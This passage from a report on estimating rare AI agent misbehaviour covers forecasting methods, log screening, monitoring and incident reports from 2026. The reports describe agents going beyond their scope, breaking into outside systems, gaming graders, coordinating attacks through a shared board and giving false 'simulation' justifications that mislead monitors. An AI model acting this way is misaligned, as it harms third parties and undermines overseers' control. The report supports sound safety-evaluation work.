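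They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, varying the system prompt. The forecasts were again much more accurate than the simpler method's in predicting how many system prompts would lead the model to choose the misaligned answer. But they note that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in open-ended work, and the gap Ozer and Nti found between behaviour in dilemmas and in coding runs suggests that this caution is justified.

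The method assumes that test queries come from the same mix as the queries in use, and that the line stays straight well beyond the tested range. Jones and colleagues checked the method only up to about three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test set. They expect it to work for billions of queries, but nobody has the data to confirm that.

### Why the forecast can come out too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) made the most direct criticism of the method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They reported that its forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried on real user prompts from the toxic category of a collection. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others.

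The forecast's error can come from three sources. Chance variation in the highest scores tends to make the forecast slightly too high. If the tail of the score distribution curves, the forecast can be too high or too low. The dangerous error occurs when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. In one experiment, unusually effective attack prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 prompts would contain none of them 87% of the time, but 891 prompts in use would contain at least one about 94% of the time. When the test set contains none, its scores describe only the ordinary prompts, and fitting the line more carefully cannot correct for that.

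Broken tasks are the obvious example for agents. Suppose that 0.3% of real tasks are impossible as set, and that the agent goes out of scope only on those tasks, 5% of the time. The overall rate is then 0.015%, or 150 cases in a million runs. A random sample of 300 tasks would contain about one broken task, and the agent would almost certainly not go out of scope on any of the 300. If the tester used all 300 runs on broken tasks, the agent would go out of scope in about 15, and multiplying that 5% by the 0.3% share would give the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest the same kind of oversampling, followed by a correction, for rare failures. This requires a decent estimate of how common each kind of task is, which developers can get from their logs and outside testers often can't.

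Random sampling can't find behaviour triggered only by inputs that don't exist yet. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, argues that examining a model's internals is more promising for such cases than sampling its outputs.

Applying the forecast to agents is harder still, because the tester has to estimate a probability for each task, not just for each response. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each at $10 per attempt costs $1 million. Jones and colleagues note that only the highest scores matter, so a tester can stop sampling a query once its score is clearly not among them. For agents, it might be cheaper to grade each run, for example by how many steps the agent took towards a system outside its scope.

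Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to an agent, which they believe was its first use outside language models. The agent was a small program that learned to cross a grid while avoiding traps, and its score was how far it fell short of the best possible result. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps, so the usual test set contained none of them and the forecasts failed. Training the agent to make the forecasts accurate cut their squared error by a factor of 14 and also reduced the agent's worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that training against a score can make it a poorer measure of what testers care about. No published study seems to have checked whether the scores of agents with a command line and network access follow a straight line.

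### Making rare events happen more often

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation. The tester samples from a modified version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weights each result by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. If the modified model misbehaves in a tenth of samples, and each of those samples was 10,000 times less likely under the original, the original's rate is 1 in 100,000.

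Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, used this method to estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the compute used to modify the model. The models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the events were outputs whose true probability could be checked. Over a long agent run, the importance weights multiply at every token, so small differences between the two models can make the estimate very unstable. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous. An agent modified to attack outside systems would need much better isolation than OpenAI's agents had.

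Testers without such access can estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for prompts that make models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. At each stage, they kept the prompts with the most extreme answers and searched near them for prompts that produced even more extreme answers. They estimated the probability by multiplying the shares kept at each stage, so four stages that each keep one prompt in ten would reach events as rare as 1 in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on two commercial models through ordinary queries. The researchers say not to read the probabilities as rates in real use, because they apply to an artificial mix of prompts.

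An agent's run has stages, such as getting stuck, looking around the network and finding a login. A tester could save the state of runs that reach one stage and start many new runs from there, as Anthropic did when it replayed its incidents. This gives useful estimates of how likely each later step is, provided the tester also records how often ordinary runs reach the first stage.

### When one discovery reaches the other runs

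This arithmetic is wrong if agents learn from one another. Suppose a developer launches 30,000 runs, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding and using a way to act outside its scope. The runs might be independent, or the agents might share a message board, where the first discovery leads 500 others to copy it.

| | Independent runs | Shared message board |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that nothing happens | 5% | 5% |
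| Average number of agents that go out of scope | 3 | About 480 |
| Chance that more than 100 do | Practically zero | 95% |
| Chance that a separate 300-run test is clean | 97% | 97% |

In both cases, agents make the discovery on their own at the same rate, and the chance of a clean test is the same. Multiplying that rate by the number of runs would give the right estimate for the first case but one about 160 times too low for the second.

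The July attack resembled the second case. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, though Wijk and colleagues caution that some may have taken part only briefly. The 90% figure also can't be generalised to every agent OpenAI launched, because only about 1,200 out of tens of thousands used the board, and many of those had gone looking for a way to cheat before they found the board.

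Starting a board was less unusual than it seems from the rest of the story. Agents had set up a different board about five hours before the main one, and the founder of the main board did not know about it. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, two foundings is a rate of one in 15,000, and a test of 300 isolated runs would have had a 98% chance of missing the behaviour. The share of agents willing to start a board was probably higher, since agents that came across an existing board had no need to start another.

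Epidemiologists describe such spread with a number R, which here is the average number of further agents that each participant brings in. If R is below 1, one discovery leads on average to 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) participants, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, participation can grow until no agents are left to join or somebody intervenes. If each agent's messages reach ten others, R is above 1 when more than one reader in ten acts on them.

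*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to agents, measuring how readily they take up an unsafe plan. In each of 20 scenarios, the researchers gave an agent a task and recorded whether it carried out a prohibited action. Across four model set-ups, this happened in 0–5% of normal tasks. When the researchers inserted a fragment of another agent's work that was already heading towards the prohibited action, and told the agent to continue, the figure rose to 40–95%. That was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they asked directly for the harmful result.

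With so few scenarios, the normal figure could be well below the true rate. If a set-up ran each scenario once, 20 clean results would still be consistent with a rate of up to 14%. The inserted work also appeared as part of the agent's own history, which may be more persuasive than a message from a stranger. The team, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, says it did not observe an outbreak spreading by itself. Still, the experiment suggests that how an agent behaves alone is an unreliable guide to how it behaves after contact with others.

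Two other studies support this. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), a follow-up to Ozer and Nti's coding experiments, found that one teammate's admission of cheating can lead others to cheat more and adopt the same excuse. One honest teammate can reduce cheating. Messages had no effect on agents that had already made up their minds. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), the chance that an agent adopts a claim follows an S-shaped curve, staying low at first and then climbing steeply. Removing a claim that has taken hold in a group is harder than preventing it from taking hold. If misconduct spreads in the same way, a test with five agents could stay on the flat part of the curve while a launch with 5,000 reaches the steep part.

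Runs can also depend on each other without any communication, because all the runs in one sandbox share its mistakes. Thirty thousand clean runs in a properly sealed sandbox provide a lot of evidence about the agent in that sandbox, but only one observation of whether sandbox builders seal their sandboxes properly.

### Testing groups of agents

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the assembled system, with its infrastructure, over many rounds of interaction, because agents that pass individually can still fail together. Each group of agents then counts as one trial. If 60 separate groups of 50 agents all stay within scope, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 5% on the chance that such a group goes wrong. The same test includes 3,000 individual runs, which give an upper bound of about 0.1% on how often an agent starts out-of-scope behaviour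 on its own, so testers should report both figures.

Testing groups of agents takes a lot of compute, but a tester can measure separately how often agents start an escalation and how often they follow one. Starting one is rare and takes many runs to detect. Following one may be common, in which case 60 runs with a planted message and 60 without would reveal it. The message could come from an invented agent that describes an out-of-scope shortcut to a harmless decoy. It should arrive before the agent's first attempt, given the finding about agents that had already decided. The tester should count how many agents take the shortcut and how many pass it on, because the second number determines whether R exceeds 1. A third set of runs, with a message from an agent that reports the shortcut, would show whether an honest peer makes agents less likely to take it.

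Testers also need to know which runs can pass information to each other. Wu and colleagues examined 14 published evaluation set-ups and found several possible channels between runs that were supposed to be separate. In one popular coding harness, the default settings put separate containers on the same network, and a probe passed information from one to another. Another harness gave each project its own network, and the same kind of attempt failed. Testers can check for such channels by writing a harmless marker in one run and looking for it in another, covering package services, caches, shared storage, logins and any memory that persists between sessions. They should either remove each shared component or include it in what they test.

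If the finished product has shared memory or teams of agents, it is better to keep them in the test, because removing them would make it less realistic. It is also better to run as many agents together as the developer plans to use, for as long. Run length matters because a few long-lived agents can have far more influence than the rest. In July, an agent with a much larger budget than the board's founder took over its work and, while active, handed out about a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled, nine had received work that originated with it. A test with short budgets might never produce such a coordinator.

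If the planned number of runs is too large to test, the developer can limit how many agents can affect each other. If 30,000 runs are divided into 100 sealed cells of 300, one discovery can reach at most 299 other agents. With three discoveries expected, about 900 runs would be exposed on average instead of all 30,000. The cells must actually be separate. OpenAI believed its sandboxes were too, so the marker check is also needed here.

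A measured rate applies only to the model and conditions tested. OpenAI's review of a training run found that out-of-bounds probing became more common as training continued. Conditions also change after release. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt probably explain some of that. Testers should therefore repeat the measurement at several points in training and after any change to the harness.

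Pooling results across checkpoints can be misleading. Five checkpoints with 300 clean runs each make 1,500 runs, and the rule gives an upper limit of 0.2% on their average rate. But the final checkpoint, the one people will use, has only 300 runs and a limit of 1%. A tester with a fixed number of runs should use a few on each early checkpoint, to catch a rising trend, and most of them on the last.

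## Reading the logs and detecting an escalation in time

To estimate how often agents escalate, testers have to notice when it happens, and a pass-or-fail score gives them little help. An agent can escalate whether it passes or fails, so the score doesn't show whether it escalated. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that testers also have to study the log, the record of what the agent received, did at each step and submitted.

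### What a score leaves out

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs from public benchmarks, checked their findings against reports from METR, AISI, CAISI and Apollo Research, and sorted the problems into three groups.

| Problem | Examples from logs |
|---|---|
| The score misstates the agent's ability | Too high: agents found the answers to hacking challenges in online write-ups. Too low: a scoring bug in a METR task suite understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% |
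| The ability does not carry over to real use | Project maintainers would reject about half of the passing solutions to SWE-Bench, a test of software repair |
| The run contains harm that the score ignores | Agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount |

Escalations can go unnoticed in the first and third groups. An agent that succeeds by cheating gets credit for a skill it may not have. An agent that tries to cheat and fails gets an ordinary zero, as when OpenAI's o3 looked for a leaked solution and didn't find it. A coding agent that fails by deleting an entire Git branch (a separate line of work in a software project) gets the same score as one that fails because of a syntax error.

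Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those 25 tasks, the 13 models' average chance of passing a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to break the airline's policy under pressure from a customer, though the two models had similar scores.

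Faulty tasks matter as much as the corrected score to anyone looking for escalations, because agents have repeatedly gone outside a task's limits when they couldn't solve it as set. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a similar review of 6,390 transcripts, which found refusals and faulty tools that scores alone would have shown as ordinary failures.

Kirgis and colleagues agree that better benchmarks would help, but they doubt that anyone can foresee every shortcut, and the incidents of July 2026 support them. In a capability test, success by an unexpected route can partly count as success, since an agent that breaks into the grader has shown some skill. But the test is meant to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, and the route it took is often the most useful evidence about that.

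### Deciding what to look for and recording it

Before the first run, testers should write down which actions would count as an escalation. The list might include contacting a system outside the task, using a login the task didn't supply, creating an account, messaging a person, exchanging data with another run, and changing the grader or the logs. Kirgis and colleagues recommend matching the standard of proof to the purpose. For a rare and serious event, a person can check every flag by hand, so the screening of the logs should miss as few events as possible, even if it raises many false alarms.

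In hacking tests, the list should depend more on an action's target than on its technique. According to *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026), a security company's summary of AISI's technical report, AISI found monitoring hard partly because permitted and forbidden actions both look like hacking. A list of approved websites wouldn't separate them either. Much of the damage AISI's agents attempted was on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and the test's purpose covered downloading a tool from GitHub but not creating fake accounts there.

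The log has to include the agent's full instructions, which can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider may each add some. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt put the intended entry point out of scope, and a reviewer who saw only the agents' actions would not have known this.

In long runs, the harness often replaces older text with a summary. Pignati reports that in AISI's runs this could turn a suspicion that a target was a real person into a firm statement that the target was simulated. Testers should keep the original text as well as the summaries. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping network records alongside transcripts, with enough detail to spot a scope violation promptly. These records also provide evidence that does not depend on what the agent wrote about itself.

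Finally, testers need a complete list of runs. Anthropic's July review relied on an AI agent's search, which missed the transcripts containing the January incident. Comparing the transcripts with the records of every job launched would probably have exposed the gap.

### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose a tester has 100,000 runs, and 10 of them contain an escalation. An automated screen catches 80% of escalations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs.

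| | Escalation | No escalation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | about 100 | about 108 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 99,890 | about 99,892 |

Only about 7% of the flags are real escalations, even though the screen wrongly flags just one harmless run in a thousand. At half an hour per flag, a person could check them all in about 54 hours. If the tester loosened the screen so that it caught 95% of escalations but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, it would catch one or two more escalations, and checking the flags would take about 505 hours.

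An AI reader's published accuracy can be very misleading here. Kirgis and colleagues compared two models' judgements of τ-Bench tasks with their own. GPT-5 found 92% of the faulty tasks, and 66% of the tasks it flagged were faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96%, and 73% of its flags were correct. Those shares of correct flags look good because half the tasks were faulty. GPT-5 also flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks (48%), and a screen with that error rate would flag about 48,000 harmless runs in the example above. A real screen should do much better, because spotting a login that the task didn't supply is easier than judging whether an answer key is fair, but testers have to measure its false-flag rate on ordinary runs.

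People should also read a random sample of the runs that the screen did not flag. By the rule of three, a sample of 300 would probably reveal any behaviour that occurs in at least 1% of those runs, including behaviour nobody thought to put on the list. But random reading is nearly useless for counting rare misses. A sample of 1,000 unflagged runs from the example would have only a 2% chance of containing either of the two missed escalations, and if all 1,000 were clean, there could still be as many as about 300 misses by the rule of three.

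A better way to estimate the misses is to plant known escalations from past incidents or simulations among the transcripts, without telling reviewers which they are. If the screen catches 40 of 50 planted cases, its catch rate is 80% (95% interval 67% to 89%). Dividing the eight real events it found by those rates gives an estimated total of about 10, with a range of 9 to 12. That range doesn't account for chance variation in the eight. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted cases resemble real ones.

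Comparing two screens gives an estimate of how many escalations both missed, without planted cases. Suppose the first screen finds eight escalations, the second finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second screen found half of the first screen's escalations, so if the two work independently, it finds about half of all escalations, and the total is about 12. Together they found 10, so both missed about two. To be independent, the screens need different evidence, such as transcripts for one and network records for the other. Two AI readers that trust the same misleading explanation will miss the same runs, and the estimate of missed escalations will be too low.

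Kirgis and colleagues suggest counting how often a behaviour appears in passed and failed runs. If agents cheat almost only in runs that fail, the cheating has barely inflated the score. This works for judging a capability score, but testers looking for escalations should read the failures at least as carefully as the passes, because a stuck agent has more reason to look for a workaround.

### Where automated reading fails

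Agents often state their intentions in their reasoning before they act, so their reasoning is valuable to a monitor. In the attack on Hugging Face, many agents wrote plainly that they were outside the task. But reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Claude Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation would have misled one of Anthropic's monitors. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt AISI's July evaluation as a simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies and warns that such justifications could make monitoring harder.

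One remedy is to run a second monitor that sees only the agent's actions and their targets. It will lack context and raise more false alarms, but a bad argument in the agent's reasoning can't mislead it.

Anthropic tested its other defences against the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the checks in the automatic mode of its coding product would have blocked two. These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the monitors would do against new incidents, because Anthropic already knew about these three when it ran the tests.

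Cost is another limit. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading logs is cheap compared with running more tests, because an agent processes its growing history again at every step, while a reader needs only a few passes. That holds for one well-defined question, but an open-ended investigation is much more expensive. For its part in the outside investigation into the Hugging Face attack, METR spent about $400,000 on API credits for AI models, and warned that it had to rely on unreliable AI analysts. If all of that went on the roughly 1,300 transcripts, it comes to about $300 each. At that price, reading 100,000 runs would cost $30 million, so testers need a cheap first screen and can afford to read closely only what it flags.

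An AI model may also refuse to read the logs. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* reports, as preliminary information, that Hugging Face's responders used AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 events and that the guardrails of leading models blocked some of the analysis. Transcripts of hacking tests are full of attack code, so testers should check before the evaluation that the model they chose will process them.

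Tools can make human checking faster. AISI has released Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to examine closely, and compare their interpretation with the transcript.

### How long testers took to notice

| Behaviour | Began | Testers noticed | What prompted the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's agents targeted real people | 25 July 2026 | 28 July | An alert about unusual network traffic |
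| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January 2026 | August | Gathering transcripts for METR |

The date of 24 July comes from *Evaluations never sealed*, a chronology on a personal blog. By its account, Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day its review began and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in Anthropic's files since April.

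None of these discoveries came from a routine reading of the evaluation's own logs. AISI was the quickest because its security team watches network traffic in general and received an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI says monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Outsiders also noticed while the agent was still working. A GitHub user tested its code in an isolated environment, and someone warned publicly that the code was malicious.

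According to the same chronology, Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about the break-in by one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore seems to have learned of that break-in through a series of reviews that its own disclosure had started. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the cases to one faulty evaluation scenario. When several developers use the same test and one finds a fault in it, the others need to know quickly.

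Even AISI's hour would have been too long in some cases, since 15 real systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package in about that time. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a reviewer who waited for a run to finish might have read about the harm more than a day after it happened. Reviewers can correct a score by reading the logs afterwards, but to prevent harm they need to monitor the run as it happens.

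### Running a test as a live operation

AISI's technical report names five possible contributing factors, which Pignati lists:

1. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.
2. The developers' classifiers against dangerous hacking requests were off.
3. Nobody, human or AI, reviewed the agents' actions before they took effect.
4. A mistake in the prompt left some agents with no permitted way to succeed.
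5. The instructions did not say what agents must not do on the internet.

All five concern the set-up, and AISI could have changed any of them. The first two were defensible because they helped to show the models' full ability, and because replacing internet access with a fixed set of tools might have revealed the intended solution. The other three did little to make the test more informative.

The set-up was only part of the cause. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari (2026) reports that Anthropic replayed the AISI run from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Mythos 5 had written the transcript, which may have made it more likely than the others to carry on. Still, the large gap suggests that the same weak set-up was much more dangerous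 with Mythos 5 than with the other models, so testers should review the set-up again for each new model.

AISI has since begun adding a language-model monitor that reviews actions before they take effect, and finer network controls that let it grant access to part of the internet instead of all of it. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. AISI is also checking prompts for ambiguity about scope and making sure that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It was rescanning roughly 40,000 past runs to find out whether it had missed earlier cases. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

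Other organisations made related changes. Anthropic set requirements for outside partners to meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking, and it added a deliberately broken hacking task to its pre-release tests. OpenAI said it would improve its monitoring and its conditions for stopping a test, and set clearer procedures for reporting incidents. Irregular plans a white paper on running hacking evaluations securely.

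Monitoring helps only if someone acts on it. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents using the forbidden message board and advised that the run could continue. A tester can make a similar decision less likely by writing the stopping conditions in advance and naming one person on each shift who can stop the test without asking permission. That person should not be responsible for finishing the evaluation on time.

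The screening example is a reason to split the decision in two. A flag can automatically pause only the run that caused it. With 108 flags in 100,000 runs, this would interrupt about one run in a thousand, a small disruption even though most of the pauses would be unnecessary. The named person then decides whether to resume that run or stop all of them. If the flagged agent has reached a shared service or exchanged data with other runs, all runs should stop immediately, because other agents may already be using what it found. A pause can also reveal to an agent that someone is watching, so testers should record which runs were paused and check whether those agents behaved differently afterwards.

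The plan should also name the people to contact. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that on 28 July, AISI disabled access to the tested models for all its users and briefed the authorities, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI informed OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert. Developers may be running the same model elsewhere under similar conditions, so they should hear about an escalation on the first day, even if the testers don't yet fully understand it.

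## Writing down a forecast and deciding what a clean result permits

Testers can measure how surprising a result is only if someone wrote down a forecast before the run. In July 2026, OpenAI expected its ExploitGym agents to stay inside their sandboxes, but nobody seems to have written down how often the agents would try to leave. The company could then call the attack rare and unexpected, and outsiders had no figure to check that description against.

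Vague predictions don't help much either. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI predicted that many models from other developers would "soon" have comparable abilities, without giving a date. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This describes the uncertainty honestly, but no outcome could count against it.

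A usable forecast specifies a behaviour, the conditions, a rate or level, a date and a degree of confidence. In this invented example, a company is about to run agents on its own coding work.

| Part | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | An agent tries to connect to a machine outside its task's list, whether or not it gets through, according to the network records |
| Conditions | The current model in the product harness, up to 10 million tokens a run, no contact between agents |
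| Rate | 6 runs in 10,000, with a range of 2 to 20 |
| Date | Runs started in March 2027, with a final count by 14 April |
| Confidence | 80% that the rate falls in the range; 5% that any attempt gets into a system somebody else owns |

### Scoring the forecast

Suppose the company runs 40,000 agents in March. The forecast implies 24 runs with an attempt, or between 8 and 80, and the count comes to 130. That is 32.5 in 10,000, about 5.4 times the central estimate and well outside the range. (The testers should first divide the count by their screen's catch rate, or poor monitoring will make a low forecast look accurate.)

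One miss proves little, because an 80% range should miss one time in five. Over 20 forecasts, about 16 results should fall inside their ranges. If only nine do, the testers are overconfident, since well-calibrated 80% ranges would do that badly by chance less than once in a thousand times. The direction of the misses matters more. If nearly all the missed results lie above their ranges, the testers are under-predicting and can raise their next forecast by the typical ratio of result to forecast.

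The 5% chance of a break-in needs another kind of score. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. If one launch in 20 leads to a break-in, a forecaster who always said 5% averages 0.0475, and one who always said 0% averages 0.05, so the Brier score barely penalises a tester who had ruled out the event. The logarithmic score, −ln of the probability given to what actually happened, is better for rare, severe behaviour because it averages 0.20 for the first forecaster and is infinite for the second.

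### METR's judgement and what happened in July

The closest thing to a published forecast of the Hugging Face attack is METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR judged that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially "in the coming months". METR later specified in a progress report that the agents could not hide a sizeable deployment from an active investigation or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

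Four months after the assessment window closed, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were working together on an attack nobody had approved. METR was right that agents had the means and the motive for something like this. It was also right about what would limit them, because OpenAI began stopping the runs on the day it started a serious investigation. But OpenAI wasn't seriously investigating for most of July, and the agents had been back on the internet for eleven days before an alert prompted it to start. The agents were weak at stealth, as METR had said, but they didn't need it because nobody was reading the reasoning in which many of them openly described their plans.

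The judgement was less useful as a guide to harm. A deployment can be easy to shut down and still do a lot of damage first, so a reader who took "not highly robust" as reassurance would have been misled. METR's category also fits what happened in July only loosely, because OpenAI had launched all these agents itself, though nobody had authorised their cooperation or their targets. The evidence was two months old when METR published it on 19 May, and by then an agent at OpenAI had already left the first note on the package service.

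METR attached no probability, firm date or scale of robustness to its expectation, so nobody can score it properly. For example, it could have given a 70% chance that, by 31 August, agents at one of the four companies would keep up unauthorised activity for a week before staff stopped it. That forecast would have come true in July. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026, which would be a good time to add the numbers.

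### The record on capability

Forecasts of what agents can do are easier to check. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the later data, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR had noted from the start that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for this and kept the slower figure as its headline estimate.

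Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for several models, including 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Extending each trend from that point gives these forecasts:

| Model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.5 hours | 3.3 hours | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2.7 hours | 10.7 hours | 12 hours |

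The second row is the only fair test of the faster trend, because that trend already used data from 2025. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is very noisy, but even the bottom of its range, 5 hours, is nearly twice what the slower trend predicted. *METR Time Horizons* also forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. METR's tests are now too close to saturation to test that forecast.

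Experts close to the work have also underestimated the pace of progress. METR's recent investigation of Anthropic found capabilities advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the July attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The top of that range is the bottom of METR's, though the two measures may not be quite the same. According to Mowshowitz, the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, so an outside tester who extrapolates from public models will tend to under-predict the capabilities of the models a laboratory is already running.

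Forecasts can also over-predict what agents do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks built from tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. That is a good reason to discount benchmark trends when predicting office work, but a weaker one when predicting escalation, because an agent trying a stolen login also learns at once whether it worked.

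Before trusting a trend line, testers can hide their most recent results, fit several curves to the rest and see which best predicts the hidden ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this method to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three.

The best record of forecasts of model behaviour is still the comparison of predicted and actual rates by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI. It mainly covers chat replies, and no developer has published a comparable series for agents.

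### What the fall in pretraining loss does to extrapolation

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of unfamiliar text before it has any further training in skills or conduct. In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported this loss on OpenAI's own code for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR, leaving out one internal model. The lines show loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

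Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and the author of its post, reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over three years at the old pace and about five months at the new one. A tester who planned the next major evaluation from the old trend would be more than two years late.

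The new trend could also mislead. The pseudonymous forum writer gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then benefited from two years of research at once. If so, the steep trend is a one-off catch-up and will flatten. OpenAI's explanation, which mostly credits long-term investment in research and compute, is compatible with this. Mowshowitz also relays a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens partway through the series, which could distort the curve.

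A bigger difficulty is that loss is a poor guide to which abilities a model will have. According to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, yet scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Nearly all of that gain came from training after the loss was fixed. OpenAI's loss also broke from its trend when two capability indexes, Epoch's and METR's, did not. On 5 December, METR published a possible explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as the Swedish site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

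A fall in loss is a good reason to test earlier and more widely, but it is a poor basis for predicting any particular behaviour. When two trends give different dates, it is safer to schedule the next test by the earlier one, because a late test may come after the harm, even though testing early may mean spending money on a test that wasn't needed.

### Working out a safety margin

A safety margin is the gap testers keep between a measured result and the level at which they would have to act. It should cover the known errors in the measurement and the progress likely before the next test.

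Suppose a laboratory decides that its current sandboxes are adequate until its models reach an 80% time horizon of 40 hours on hacking tasks. The 40 hours are invented. The other figures are AISI's estimates: about 2 hours, doubling every 4.7 months, with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours, doubling roughly every 2.9 months, with 50 million. The time left is:

months left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

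| Assumption | Current horizon | Time until 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The low-budget score is right | 2 hours | 20 months |
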